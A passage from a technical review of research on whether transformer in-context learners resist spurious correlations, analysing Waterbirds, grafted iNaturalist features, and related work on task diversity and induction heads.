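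The effect on 1-NN follows from the geometry. Take two images $a$ and $b$ with opposite backgrounds, and let $r$ be the length of $\tilde s$. The squared distance between them becomes

$$\|x_a-x_b+2\tilde s\|^2=\|x_a-x_b\|^2+4\,\tilde s\cdot(x_a-x_b)+4r^2.$$

If $\tilde s$ is roughly perpendicular to the differences between embeddings, the middle term is small and the squared distance between images with different backgrounds grows by about $4r^2$. The squared distance between images with the same background doesn't change, and it is at most $2r^2$ if their embeddings have length $r$ and are no more than 90 degrees apart. So the nearest neighbour will nearly always share the query's background. A waterbird on land then gets the right label only if its closest match among the land images is another waterbird. In a context of 512, only about 25 of the 256 land images show waterbirds.

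Models trained and tested on Waterbirds-severe had the following worst-group accuracies. The last column compares the results at 512 examples with those on ordinary Waterbirds.

| Method | 4 examples | 32 | 128 | 512 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.0 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 82.0 | −2.8 |
| Ordinary with permutation | 10.9 | 58.4 | 74.3 | 77.5 | −15.1 |
| Balanced-query training | 82.6 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.1 | −4.8 |
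| Balanced-query with permutation | 61.9 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 90.2 | −1.8 |
| 1-NN | 5.4 | 27.9 | 52.6 | 71.2 | −22.2 |
| ERM | 6.8 | 35.3 | 45.8 | 75.7 | −12.8 |
| GroupDRO | 7.4 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 86.9 | −4.2 |

With permutation and 512 examples, balanced-query training scores 0.65 points below ordinary training on Waterbirds but 12.7 points above it on Waterbirds-severe. The standard deviations across runs are 4.1 points for ordinary training and 2.7 for balanced-query training, so the 12.7-point gap is well outside the usual variation. Strengthening the background lowered the ordinary models' scores by 15 points and the balanced-query models' scores by fewer than 2. If the embeddings alone had made the models robust, it should have hurt both.

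The ordinary models did not collapse completely, probably because a 95% accurate reading of the bird still outweighs a background that is right 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds favour the bird by 19 to 9, or about 2.1 to 1, as with the clearer cow and camel photographs. The same calculation gives 1.9 to 1 for unmodified ResNet-50 embeddings, so the background in Waterbirds-severe may compete with the bird no more strongly than it already does in the embeddings of a weaker encoder.

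As the context grows from 4 to 16 examples, 1-NN, ERM and GroupDRO all get worse, falling to between 1.9% and 3.5%, and then they improve sharply at 32. This pattern suggests that the shorter contexts contained no minority images, which would happen if the experimenters rounded 10% of eight images per class down to zero. The bird and the background would then match the labels equally well, so the examples would give no reason to prefer either. Balanced-query training with permutation nonetheless reached 75.9% with 16 examples. The model must have learned to prefer the bird during training, since the embeddings now make the background easier to read. The ordinary permuted models reached 46.2%, so they seem to have learned a weaker preference for the bird.

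Without permutation, the two training methods again perform similarly. Harutyunyan and colleagues take this as a sign that neither resists the spurious correlation. That conclusion seems too strong, because the models lost only 3 to 5 points when the background became perfectly readable. But these models ignore their context and have trained on the whole dataset, so their accuracy does not show what an in-context learner can do with 512 examples.

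Waterbirds-severe also has a weakness, in that its added signal is artificially uniform. Permutation reorders the entries of the added vector without changing their sizes, so a transformer could learn to discount any large difference that splits the images cleanly in two. Real backgrounds may be harder to remove. Darbinyan and colleagues found that the bird and the background were entangled in the embeddings, and that discarding the dimensions most sensitive to the background helped with ResNet-50 but not with DINOv2. An additive background is still partly realistic, because Zaazou and Thomas show that the embeddings of CLIP-like models are close to a sum of a foreground component and a background component.

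### The transformer's random starting weights

Even untrained transformers favour some outputs over others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of random tokens (units of text) to untrained language models and recorded which token each model ranked as most likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased model would rarely choose any one token. In one small GPT-2-style model, the favourite token came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a random draw. One 1.2-billion-parameter model chose the same token for 10.2% of sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a different random seed produced a different favourite. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-2-style model, where the favourite never exceeded 0.09% of choices.

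Li and colleagues trace the preference to the layers that process each position separately. The activation functions in these layers treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the representations of unrelated sequences towards a shared direction. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over positions. In a 12-layer model, the final representations of unrelated inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.46. The similarity was 0.25 without attention and close to zero with attention alone. Some trace of the initial bias survives training, but the correlation between the trained and untrained models' outputs is small.

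None of this measures a preference between core and spurious features. Li and colleagues' models favour certain outputs whatever the input. A bird classifier with an equivalent bias would tend to answer "waterbird" before training, which would help with waterbirds and hurt with landbirds, regardless of background. A preference for the bird over its background is about how the output changes with the input, and random tokens contain neither feature.

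Permutation makes a useful bias in the starting weights even less likely. A randomly initialised transformer may respond more to some input dimensions than to others, but each training sequence puts the information about the bird in different dimensions. The starting weights could consistently favour the bird only through a property that permutation doesn't change, such as the size of the signal, and in Waterbirds-severe the background signal is larger. The balanced-query models also stayed near 90% across five random seeds, each of which gave different starting weights.

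Even a bias deliberately built into the starting weights may not last. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems where several rules fit the training examples but only one gives the right answers on unseen inputs. They set the initial attention weights to favour the interactions that the right rule needs. On a parity task, these models still scored 0% on unseen inputs, the same as models with standard initial weights. Models with the same pattern in a separate, learnable attention mask scored 100%. Results were less clear on another task, where one way of setting the initial weights raised average accuracy on unseen inputs from 4% to 59%, with very large variation between runs. Structured starting weights can therefore sometimes matter, but Harutyunyan and colleagues' transformers did not have them.

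There is better evidence, from other kinds of network, that an untrained network's representation can affect which feature it learns. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small fully connected network on data with two features, one that predicted the label 90% of the time but took a nonlinear computation to extract, and one that a linear classifier could extract directly. The network favoured the easier feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time, and that feature was also easier to decode before training. A similar test for an in-context learner would probe the transformer for bird and background before training, but Harutyunyan and colleagues published probes only of trained transformers.

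### How much a biased start explains

DINOv2's bias explains most of what happens on ordinary Waterbirds, including the tie between the two permuted methods and the success of 1-NN. It can't explain the 12.7-point gap on Waterbirds-severe or the larger gap on CelebA. The encoder still limits how well a robust model can do. Waterbirds-severe made the background easy to read but left the birds as clear as before. With ResNet-50, a model would probably not reach 90% worst-group accuracy, since a linear classifier trained on balanced backgrounds reached only 82.9%. There is no evidence that the transformer's random weights contributed.

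The most important missing control is the same experiment on several encoders, with natural backgrounds. Harutyunyan and colleagues say that they did not try other embeddings because of the computation required (about 18 hours on one GPU for each Waterbirds run), and that they expect their main conclusions to hold. The comparison is feasible, since *PictSure* (2025) trained an in-context image classifier on frozen ResNet, CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings with the same in-context transformer design. If balanced queries teach a model to discount the background, their advantage over ordinary training should be larger with encoders that make the background easier to read relative to the bird. Training on versions of Waterbirds with intermediate background strengths would test the same prediction without changing the encoder.

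## Whether the trained model ignores the background

Harutyunyan and colleagues hypothesise that their single-task model learns to ignore the Waterbirds background in particular, rather than spurious features in general. They tested this on the model trained on ordinary Waterbirds with balanced queries and permutation. Its high accuracy on Waterbirds is little evidence for the hypothesis, since 1-NN and ordinary training with permutation do about as well. The evidence therefore has to come from what the model does when the task changes.

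### Swapped labels and new classes

During training, one vector always marked waterbirds and its negative always marked landbirds. If the model had stored this assignment in its weights, swapping the two vectors would make it get most answers wrong. When Harutyunyan and colleagues swapped them at test time, overall accuracy fell by only about 2 points and worst-group accuracy by about 5, so the model evidently takes the meaning of the labels from its context.

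The small loss suggests that some trace of the original assignment remained in the weights. One possible explanation, which no experiment has tested, is that the embeddings of one kind of bird are more spread out than those of the other, and the model learned which label vector usually goes with the more spread-out class.

The model also distinguished classes that it had not been trained to tell apart. On pairs of species from CUB-200, the collection of bird photographs that supplied the birds for Waterbirds, it reached 99.7% accuracy with 100 context examples. Most of these pairs are easy to distinguish, and the model had already trained on cut-out versions of some of the birds. In a stronger test, on amphibians and mammals from the wildlife photograph collection iNaturalist, it reached 98.5% with 512 examples. Neither test included a planted spurious feature. The results matter for the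 next experiment because they show that the model can follow unfamiliar labels when the classes differ clearly.

### The background as the target

Harutyunyan and colleagues then relabelled Waterbirds by background, so bird type became the spurious feature. Overall accuracy fell to 54.4% and worst-group accuracy to 9.3%.

This looks like blindness to the background, but the context kept its usual correlation, so 90% of the images with each label showed the same kind of bird. A 95% accurate reading of the bird would match the new label in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases. The linear probe on the DINOv2 embeddings read the background itself correctly only about 65% of the time. If the two readings err independently, the odds in favour of the bird when they conflict are

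$$\frac{0.86/0.14}{0.65/0.35}\approx 3.3,$$

so even an ideal learner with these readings would follow the bird and fail on the minority groups.

The overall figure is slight evidence that the model does not ignore the background completely. The queries came equally from all four groups, so each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. A model whose answers depended only on the bird would therefore score 50%, however well it recognised birds. With 8,192 test sequences, sampling error is about half a percentage point, so the background must have had a small influence on the answers.

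To test the hypothesis more directly, Harutyunyan and colleagues balanced the groups so that the bird no longer helped to predict the background. The model had 41.3% worst-group accuracy and 58.5% overall accuracy, which is 8.5 points above chance. The linear probe was 15 points above chance, so the model's margin was more than half of the probe's. The model may also have had fewer examples to learn from than the probe, which trained on 512 images. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a balanced context without repeats can hold at most 224 images.

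How strongly this result suggests that the model learned to ignore the background depends on how readable the background is. An earlier version of the paper reported a probe accuracy of about 82% but did not state the number of training examples. If 82% were the right comparison, 58.5% would be far below it. Compared with 65%, it is weak evidence that the model ignores anything. Running 1-NN and the ordinary permuted model on the same sequences would be a useful control. 1-NN involves no training, so if it also scored close to 58%, the embeddings alone could explain the result.

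### A stronger background at test time

The most extreme failure came on Waterbirds-severe, which adds a large background signal to the embeddings. The model trained on ordinary Waterbirds followed the background every time, classifying 100% of the majority-group queries correctly and 0% of the minority-group queries.

The model lost accuracy when the background signal was added, so it had not learned to ignore backgrounds in every form. It could still have learned to ignore the weaker traces of background that DINOv2 normally produces, because the added signal was absent from training.

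The contexts contained enough information for the transformer to do better. Given 512 examples from Waterbirds-severe, both ERM and 1-NN had more than 70% worst-group accuracy. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge this difference in their abstract, saying that the transformer does not generalise well to other tasks, unlike the established algorithms. The bird was still more reliable than the background, so a learner that compared the two would usually have followed the bird, but the transformer seems to have responded more to the size of the signal than to its reliability.

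The comparison with 1-NN also hints at how the transformer uses similarity. On Waterbirds-severe, the context image closest to the query nearly always has the same background, but it shows the same kind of bird often enough for 1-NN to do fairly well. A model that averaged the labels of many images with the same background would do much worse, because about 90% of the land images in the context show landbirds and the average would favour "landbird" for every waterbird on land.

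### What survives a rotation

The random-rotation test, which showed that the model does not depend on particular embedding dimensions, also helps to narrow down how it could distinguish birds from backgrounds. Rotation disrupts some properties that permutation preserves, such as the size of an embedding's largest entry or the number of entries close to zero. But for any rotation $R$ and any two embeddings $x$ and $z$,

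$$(Rx)\cdot(Rz)=x\cdot z.$$

Rotation also preserves lengths, distances and angles, because they can be computed from these products. If the model gives the bird more weight than the background, it is probably relying on the labels and some difference in this geometry.

The most obvious possible difference between the bird and background features is how far each one moves an embedding. The success of 1-NN on ordinary Waterbirds implies that changing the bird usually moves an embedding further than changing the background does. The two features could also differ in other ways that rotation preserves, such as how tightly the images cluster.

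*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, provides some evidence that size affects which feature a classifier uses. It introduces a score for each feature that predicts which of several correlated features a classifier will follow on new data. For probes trained on a model's internal activations, the score correlated strongly with the mean activation difference, roughly the distance between the two classes' average activations. The correlation was much weaker for fine-tuned classifiers. These results make size a plausible cue for the transformer here, but they don't show that the transformer uses it, because it is neither a probe nor a fine-tuned classifier.

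### A rule that has learned nothing about backgrounds

A simple calculation shows how much size could explain. Suppose each embedding has the form

$$x=\beta b\,u+\sigma s\,v+\text{noise},$$

where $b=\pm1$ is the kind of bird, $s=\pm1$ is the background, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The numbers $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are the sizes of the two signals. Now take a rule that computes the average embedding for each label in the context, subtracts one average from the other, and classifies the query by its inner product with the result. This rule uses only inner products, so rotation doesn't affect it.

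When the labels give the bird and the background agrees with them 90% of the time, the average value of $s$ in the two classes is +0.8 and −0.8. Apart from noise, the query's score is then proportional to

$$\beta^2 b+0.8\,\sigma^2 s.$$

The rule classifies by the bird if the background signal is small. In Waterbirds-severe, however, $\sigma$ is about as large as the average length of an original embedding, and the bird accounts for only part of that length, so the rule classifies by the background.

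When the labels give the background instead, the score becomes $0.8\,\beta^2 b+\sigma^2 s$, so the rule still follows the bird if $\sigma$ is small. Balancing the groups removes the first term and leaves only the faint background signal, which noise can easily outweigh. The table compares these predictions with the transformer's results.

| Test | Transformer | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | Loses about 2 points overall, 5 in the worst group | No change |
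| New classes | 98.5% to 99.7% | High if the classes differ clearly |
| Background as target, usual correlation | 54.4% overall, 9.3% in the worst group | About 50% overall, close to 0% in the worst group |
| Background as target, balanced groups | 58.5% overall, 41.3% in the worst group | Somewhat above 50% overall |
| Waterbirds-severe | 100% majority, 0% minority | 100% majority, 0% minority |

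The match does not show that the transformer uses this rule, and the loss after the label swap departs slightly from it. But the rule involves no training, so it cannot have learned to ignore a background, and it would still fail in much the same places. The transfer results are therefore what one would expect from a model that follows whichever feature separates the labelled examples most widely, when the background is faint in the embeddings.

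### Background information inside the model

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal representations encode the background. They ran 1,024 sequences through the transformer and recorded the final query's representation at various layers. At each of these layers, they trained a linear probe on 512 of the queries to predict the background and tested it on the other 512. The probe's accuracy fell between the input and the final layer in the model trained with balanced queries and permutation, but not in the ordinary model.

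This is more direct evidence than the transfer tests that the model learned to ignore the background, because it suggests that the network removes information in its input. However, the ordinary model in this comparison was trained without permutation or balanced queries, so either change could explain the difference. Permutation makes a model compare the query with its context, and those comparisons might preserve information about the bird and lose the fainter background information even if bird and background were correlated in the queries. The ordinary model trained with permutation would be the right control, since it differs only in the queries.

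There was also little background information to lose. If the probe's accuracy starts at about 65%, it can fall only 15 points before reaching chance, and the sampling error with 512 test queries is about 2 points. A linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly or in a form that changes with the context.

Even if the loss of information is real, the model might discard the background in every context, or it might keep only the feature that the labels indicate. Repeating the probes on sequences where the labels indicate the background would distinguish these possibilities, because the information would still disappear only in the first case.

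### A better test of learned disregard

Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm learned from a single task is tied to that task's spurious feature. There is good evidence that the model adapts to the labels in its context and has no general ability to find spurious features. When the background signal became strong, the model followed it, even though the context favoured the bird. Giving the model the background of every context example as an extra input during training did not make the learned algorithm more general.

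It is much less clear that the model learned to ignore the background in ordinary Waterbirds. The background has little influence on its answers, but the embeddings alone could explain that, even if the balanced queries had no effect.

The hypothesis has better support in the models trained on Waterbirds-severe itself. On that dataset the averaging rule would classify by background, but balanced-query training with permutation produced robust models, so training must have reduced the influence of the background even though it was a strong signal. The models' results with short contexts showed that at least part of their reliance on the bird was already in the weights.

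The target-swap test would be far more informative on these models, because the background is easy to read from their input. If they still failed to predict the background from balanced contexts, a faint signal could not be the reason, and the natural explanation would be that they ignore the background whatever the labels in the context. If they succeeded, whether they ignore the background would have to depend on those labels.

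## Training on many tasks whose spurious feature varies

A model trained on one task can do well on it without learning to distinguish spurious features from core ones. If the spurious feature changes from one training sequence to the next, learning to ignore a fixed feature doesn't help, and the model has to infer from the context which feature to ignore. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested whether training on such varied sequences produces a learner that can handle spurious features absent from its training data.

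### Grafting

Few datasets come with annotated spurious features, so they made their own from the wildlife photographs in iNaturalist. Their method, grafting, exchanges part of the embedding of an image in one category with the same part of an image in another. Suppose that embeddings had only six dimensions, and that typical herons and beetles looked like this:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
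|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Beetle | 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Heron after grafting | 8 | **6** | 7 | 2 | **3** | 3 |
| Beetle after grafting | 2 | **1** | 1 | 8 | **9** | 7 |

Swapping the values of dimensions 2 and 5 between 10% of the heron images and 10% of the beetle images turns those two dimensions into a spurious feature. They then indicate the right animal in 90% of the images, while the other four dimensions always do. The images with swapped values form the minority groups.

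The real embeddings have 768 dimensions. For each sequence, Harutyunyan and colleagues drew a number between 0 and 199 and picked that many dimensions at random to graft. They kept the 239 iNaturalist categories with at least 500 images and set aside 48 for testing, including all the amphibians and mammals. The other 191 categories make 18,145 possible pairs, from which they built 4 million training sequences. Each sequence has 400 context examples, split equally between the two categories. In balanced-query training, half of the queries from each category were grafted images.

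### Results on unseen categories

Every sequence is now a different task with its own four groups, so worst-group accuracy no longer applies. Harutyunyan and colleagues report minority-group accuracy instead, which counts only the queries from the groups that are rarest in their own context. With 400 examples from pairs of held-out categories, the results in per cent were:

| Method | Minority-group accuracy |
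|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.5 |
| Ordinary training with permutation | 98.2 |
| Balanced-query training | 94.9 |
| Balanced-query training with permutation | 98.6 |
| The same, with group labels in the context | 99.0 |
| 1-NN | 98.8 |
| ERM | 98.4 |
| GroupDRO | 99.0 |

The models cannot have memorised these categories, so even without permutation they must be learning from the context. Permutation still adds almost 4 points. Since the grafted dimensions differ in every sequence, the models cannot be ignoring a fixed set of dimensions.

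Balanced queries add only 0.4 points. With permutation, the standard deviations across runs are about 0.2 points, so the gain is probably real, and it removes about a fifth of the remaining errors. The same change added 42 points on CelebA. The gain is probably smaller here because the grafted feature is less reliable and smaller than the core feature.

On new images from the training categories, the models were right at least 99.5% of the time, so the untouched dimensions must identify the animal almost perfectly. Suppose they are right 99% of the time. When they conflict with a grafted feature that is right 90% of the time, they are right with 92% probability (odds of 99 to 9). Ordinary training therefore already rewards a model for following the core feature, and balancing the queries only raises the appropriate confidence in that feature from 92% to 99%.

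The grafts are also small. Even the largest covers only 199 of the 768 dimensions, or 26%, and the average graft covers 13%. Take the averaging rule from the Waterbirds analysis, which compares the query with the average embedding for each label and has learned nothing about spurious features. If the difference between two categories is spread evenly over the dimensions and the graft covers a fraction $f$ of them, the rule's score for a grafted image is proportional to

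$$(1-f)-0.8f,$$

where a positive score means the right answer. For the largest graft the score is 0.53. The rule would start to fail only if the graft covered more than 427 dimensions, over twice the maximum in these experiments.

A model could therefore do very well on this test without identifying the grafted dimensions. 1-NN doesn't identify them, and it scores slightly higher than balanced-query training with permutation. Harutyunyan and colleagues found almost no difference between majority-group and minority-group accuracy in their models trained with permutation, and they take this as a sign that the models hardly rely on the spurious feature. That seems right, but the reason may be that the feature is only a small part of the embeddings. Grafts of 500 dimensions would be a better test, provided the remaining 268 still identify the animal.

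### Transfer to Waterbirds

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested the iNaturalist models on both versions of Waterbirds, without further training. The models had trained on contexts of 400 and their position encoding does not extend well to longer ones, so the longest context in this test was 256. Worst-group accuracy at that length was as follows:

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
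| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary training with permutation | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| Balanced-query training | 84.6 | 63.8 |
| Balanced-query training with permutation | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with group labels in the context | 91.0 | 0.4 |
| 1-NN | 92.0 | 61.7 |
| ERM | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | 89.8 | 78.6 |

On ordinary Waterbirds, a model given balanced-query training with permutation scores within about 2 points of one trained the same way on Waterbirds itself (92.1%), despite never having seen the task. This is weak evidence that the model can identify a spurious feature, because ordinary training with permutation does equally well and the background is faint in these embeddings.

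On Waterbirds-severe, the permuted models misclassify nearly every minority example, even with group labels, which give the model the background of every context image. Group labels helped on iNaturalist, but on Waterbirds-severe worst-group accuracy with them was only 0.4%, while GroupDRO reached 78.6% with the same information. The model's learned use of group labels did not carry over to a spurious feature of a different form.

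The models without permutation did much better, at 57% to 64%, although results for balanced-query training varied widely between runs (standard deviation 12 points). Harutyunyan and colleagues leave open why permutation makes this failure worse. One possibility is that without permutation each dimension keeps its meaning, so training on 191 categories can teach a model which directions in the embedding space distinguish animals. If the added background vector lies mostly in other directions, the model would give it little weight. A model trained with permutation can't learn these directions in training and has to infer from the context which directions matter.

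The results with four examples fit this explanation. Four examples probably include no minority images, and the permuted models then follow the background almost completely, with worst-group accuracy below 3%. The unpermuted models score about 50%, which is no better than guessing but means that something other than the context is limiting the background's influence. If this explanation is right, their partial robustness comes from in-weights learning.

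Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the size of the added background vector to find where the permuted models fail. Their best variant, which combined permutation and group labels with a technique meant to encourage induction heads, performed well until the vector reached about 40% of the average length of an embedding.

A rough calculation suggests why the limit might lie there. Let $r$ be the average length, and suppose that the embeddings of different animals are about perpendicular, which puts them $\sqrt2\,r$ apart. Exchanging 199 of the 768 dimensions then moves an embedding by about

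$$\sqrt{199/768}\times\sqrt2\,r\approx 0.72\,r.$$

Switching the background moves it by twice the length of the added vector, or $0.8\,r$ at the 40% mark. So the model fails at about the point where the background becomes larger than any graft in its training. This could be a coincidence, since any rule that favours large differences must fail at some size. Training on larger grafts would show whether the point of failure changes.

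Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that the model may have specialised in grafted features. They acknowledge that they tried only one type of spurious feature, and recommend varying the strength of the correlation, the balance of the labels and the number of spurious features. In their training data, the specific spurious feature changed constantly, but the correlation was always 90% and the two labels were always equally common.

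### Unlabelled examples as context

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) instead train on data from several environments, meaning the circumstances in which the data were collected, such as a particular hospital or writer. The goal is to do well in environments absent from training. The context consists of earlier, unlabeled inputs from the same environment as the query. For instance, an ambiguous handwritten character may be easier to read next to other characters by the same writer.

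They call their method In-Context Risk Minimization (ICRM). Each training step picks one environment and draws a sequence of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_t$ from it. The model $h$ predicts each label from its own input and the inputs before it, and training reduces the total loss

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell\big(h(x_j;\,x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),\,y_j\big).$$

At test time, inputs arrive one by one from a new environment, and each joins the context for the next.

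Their first theorem concerns long contexts from a training environment. It assumes that a long enough context reveals everything about the environment that matters for the query. The model's loss then approaches that of the best predictor that knows which environment it is in:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}H(Y\mid X,C_t)=H(Y\mid X,E).$$

Here $H$ is the average uncertainty about the label $Y$, given the input $X$ and either the context $C_t$ or the environment $E$. The advantage over a model trained on the pooled data without context is positive whenever the environment provides information about the label that the input does not. With an empty context, ICRM makes the same predictions as the pooled model.

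New environments require stronger assumptions. Gupta and colleagues suppose that each of two classes forms a Gaussian cloud. Unlabelled examples can show where the clouds are, but not which label belongs to which cloud. An algorithm can copy the label assignment from the most similar training environment. This works if the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. The theorem shows that an in-context algorithm with this property exists, but not that training will produce it.

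"Context is Environment" compares ICRM with ERM, which here means training on the pooled data without context. The table gives accuracy in the worst test environment, or in the only one for Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset.

| Dataset | Environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Writers | 59.0 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| Rotated MNIST (digits) | Angles of rotation | 80.8 | 82.5 | 88.8 |
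| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C (objects) | Types of image corruption | 9.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

On the handwriting and digit datasets, ICRM improves as the context grows, as expected if it adapts to its environment. On Camelyon17 and Tiny ImageNet-C, nearly all the gain appears without any context, so adaptation at test time can't explain it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context leads the network to learn better features. The same transformer architecture trained without context scored only 50.1% on Camelyon17 and 8.3% on Tiny ImageNet-C, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the gain.

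In the first version of *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) also trained ICRM on contexts that mixed examples from all the environments. With 100 test examples, accuracy in the worst environment fell from 70.6% to 62.9% on FEMNIST and from 88.8% to 76.6% on Rotated MNIST. It stayed the same on Tiny ImageNet-C and almost the same on Camelyon17. So training on contexts from a single environment helps on FEMNIST and Rotated MNIST. On the other two datasets, the benefit seems to come from having related images in the context, whatever their source.

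### Adapting to an environment or discarding a feature

A model that adapts well to its environment may rely more on a spurious feature, because the feature may be useful there. In the earlier example of blurry photographs of cows and camels, the shape indicates the right animal 85% of the time. Suppose the training data come equally from two countries. The landscape indicates the right animal 90% of the time in one country and 10% in the other, where the usual association is reversed.

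Across the two countries, the landscape indicates the correct animal half the time, so a model without context learns to use the shape and gets 85% accuracy in both. An in-context learner can do better by inferring the country from its context. It can do this even with unlabelled photographs, because shape and landscape indicate the same animal in 78% of photographs from the first country and 22% of those from the second. It can then follow the landscape in the first country and predict the opposite of what it suggests in the second, for 90% accuracy in both. But if its context comes from the second country and the query from the first, its answer will be right only 10% of the time.

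Training on varied environments therefore favors ignoring the landscape in a model without context, but using it in an in-context learner. Like ordinary training and unlike balanced-query training, ICRM draws the context and the query from the same environment. Neither approach is better in general. A user who expects the next photograph to come from the same country should want the model to adapt, while one who cares about accuracy on every group should not.

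Gupta and colleagues warn that in-context learners might rely on harmful spurious correlations that are highly predictive in some environments. They leave shifts in the correlation between features and labels to future work, so their experiments do not measure this risk. The new environments in their tests instead have unfamiliar writers, angles or image corruptions.

Adapting and discarding can also go together. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which

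$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_2$ is the average value of a second input $x_2$ in the current environment and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The value of $x_2$ for a single example has no effect on $y$, but it is a clue to the environment's average. A linear model without context therefore gives weight to $x_2$, and if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated it also gets the weight on $x_1$ wrong. A model that receives the averages gives $x_2$ no weight and learns the correct $\alpha$. In this case, context lets the model drop a feature that was only a stand-in for the environment. The landscape in the two countries is different, because it helps to predict the label within each of them. Gupta and colleagues also supply the averages directly in this example, whereas a real in-context learner would have to work them out.

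### How much variety is enough

A model might fail on new tasks because it trained on too few tasks or on tasks that were too similar. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated these two causes using linear functions. Each task is a 10-dimensional weight vector of length 1, so it is a point on a sphere. They trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on tasks from the whole sphere.

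When the training angle was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the centre of the training region. A 120° region covers about 94% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, which makes this result less surprising, but it covers only 75% in three dimensions, where the threshold was still close to 120°. The threshold therefore doesn't seem to depend on the share of tasks that a model has trained on. The number of layers didn't affect it either. Adding noise to the labels or switching to classification each raised the threshold to about 135°.

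Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models with different combinations of angle and number of tasks, from 4 tasks to 2,048. There were three outcomes:

- With too few tasks, the model handled only the ones it had trained on, which is in-weights learning.
- With many tasks from a narrow region, it handled new tasks from that region but not from elsewhere.
- With many tasks from a wide region, it handled tasks from the whole sphere.

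*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the threshold in the number of tasks does not depend on the choice of test tasks. This supports treating the number of tasks as a separate condition.

The iNaturalist models look like the middle case. They trained on very many tasks, but one recipe produced all the spurious features. They handle unseen categories with new grafts almost perfectly and fail on Waterbirds-severe. The comparison is only an analogy, because nobody has defined an angle between two spurious features. Goddard and colleagues also point to studies in which transformers failed on inputs from a new distribution, and on tasks whose weight vectors were perpendicular to those in training. Waterbirds-severe changes the input distribution, so more tasks of the same kind might not have helped.

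Narrow training has advantages too. With short contexts, Goddard and colleagues' specialised models predicted new tasks from their own region better than least squares did, because they had learned which tasks to expect. Similarly, training on Waterbirds-severe itself let a model avoid relying on the background with only 16 examples, too few for the established algorithms to do so.

Wurgaft and colleagues use their tradeoff between fit and complexity to explain why a model would learn a general solution at all, when memorising the training tasks nearly always gives a lower training loss. They write the log odds of the memorising solution over the generalising one as

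$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}.$$

$N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ represents its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to trained models. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. As $N$ grows, the loss term can overtake it, and the model shifts towards memorising. More tasks make memorisation more complex, which delays the shift by a factor larger than the increase in tasks. In the theory in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the in-context solution likewise appears first when there are enough tasks, and it lasts longer the more diverse they are.

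This helps to explain why varying the spurious feature discourages a fixed rule. "Ignore the background" is a simple rule when every sequence has the same backgrounds, but listing everything to ignore across millions of random grafts would be very complex. However, the generalising solution in this account is the best one for new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, which for the iNaturalist models means new grafts. The tradeoff gives no reason to expect a rule that also covers a large vector added to every dimension.

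Researchers disagree about how far in-context learners can generalise beyond their training distribution. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, when tasks are confined to low-dimensional subspaces, diverse training can produce correct answers on tasks that had zero probability in training. It reports similar behaviour in GPT-2 models. But in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their GPT-2 model often struggled with new kinds of function. It behaved as if it were choosing among the kinds it had trained on, favouring whichever had the lowest error in the test context.

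If the iNaturalist models have the same preference, those with a rule for each feature should have chosen the bird on Waterbirds-severe, where it is the more reliable guide. The permuted models almost never did, so training on varied grafts had apparently not given them a rule that could still use the bird when the background signal was so large.

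## Whether induction heads account for the result

Some of the iNaturalist models were trained with a technique meant to encourage induction heads, circuits that find an earlier match for the current item and copy what followed it. If induction heads account for robustness, models trained this way should be more robust. This is the closest Harutyunyan and colleagues come to testing the induction-head explanation directly.

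### Repeating examples from the context

In balanced-query training, a query follows every labelled example. The technique replaces each query with a random example from the context so far, with probability 0.25. Suppose the context has shown a heron labelled A and a beetle labelled B. A normal query would be a new image of a heron or beetle. A replaced query repeats one of the two images already shown, so the model can answer by finding the identical embedding and copying its label.

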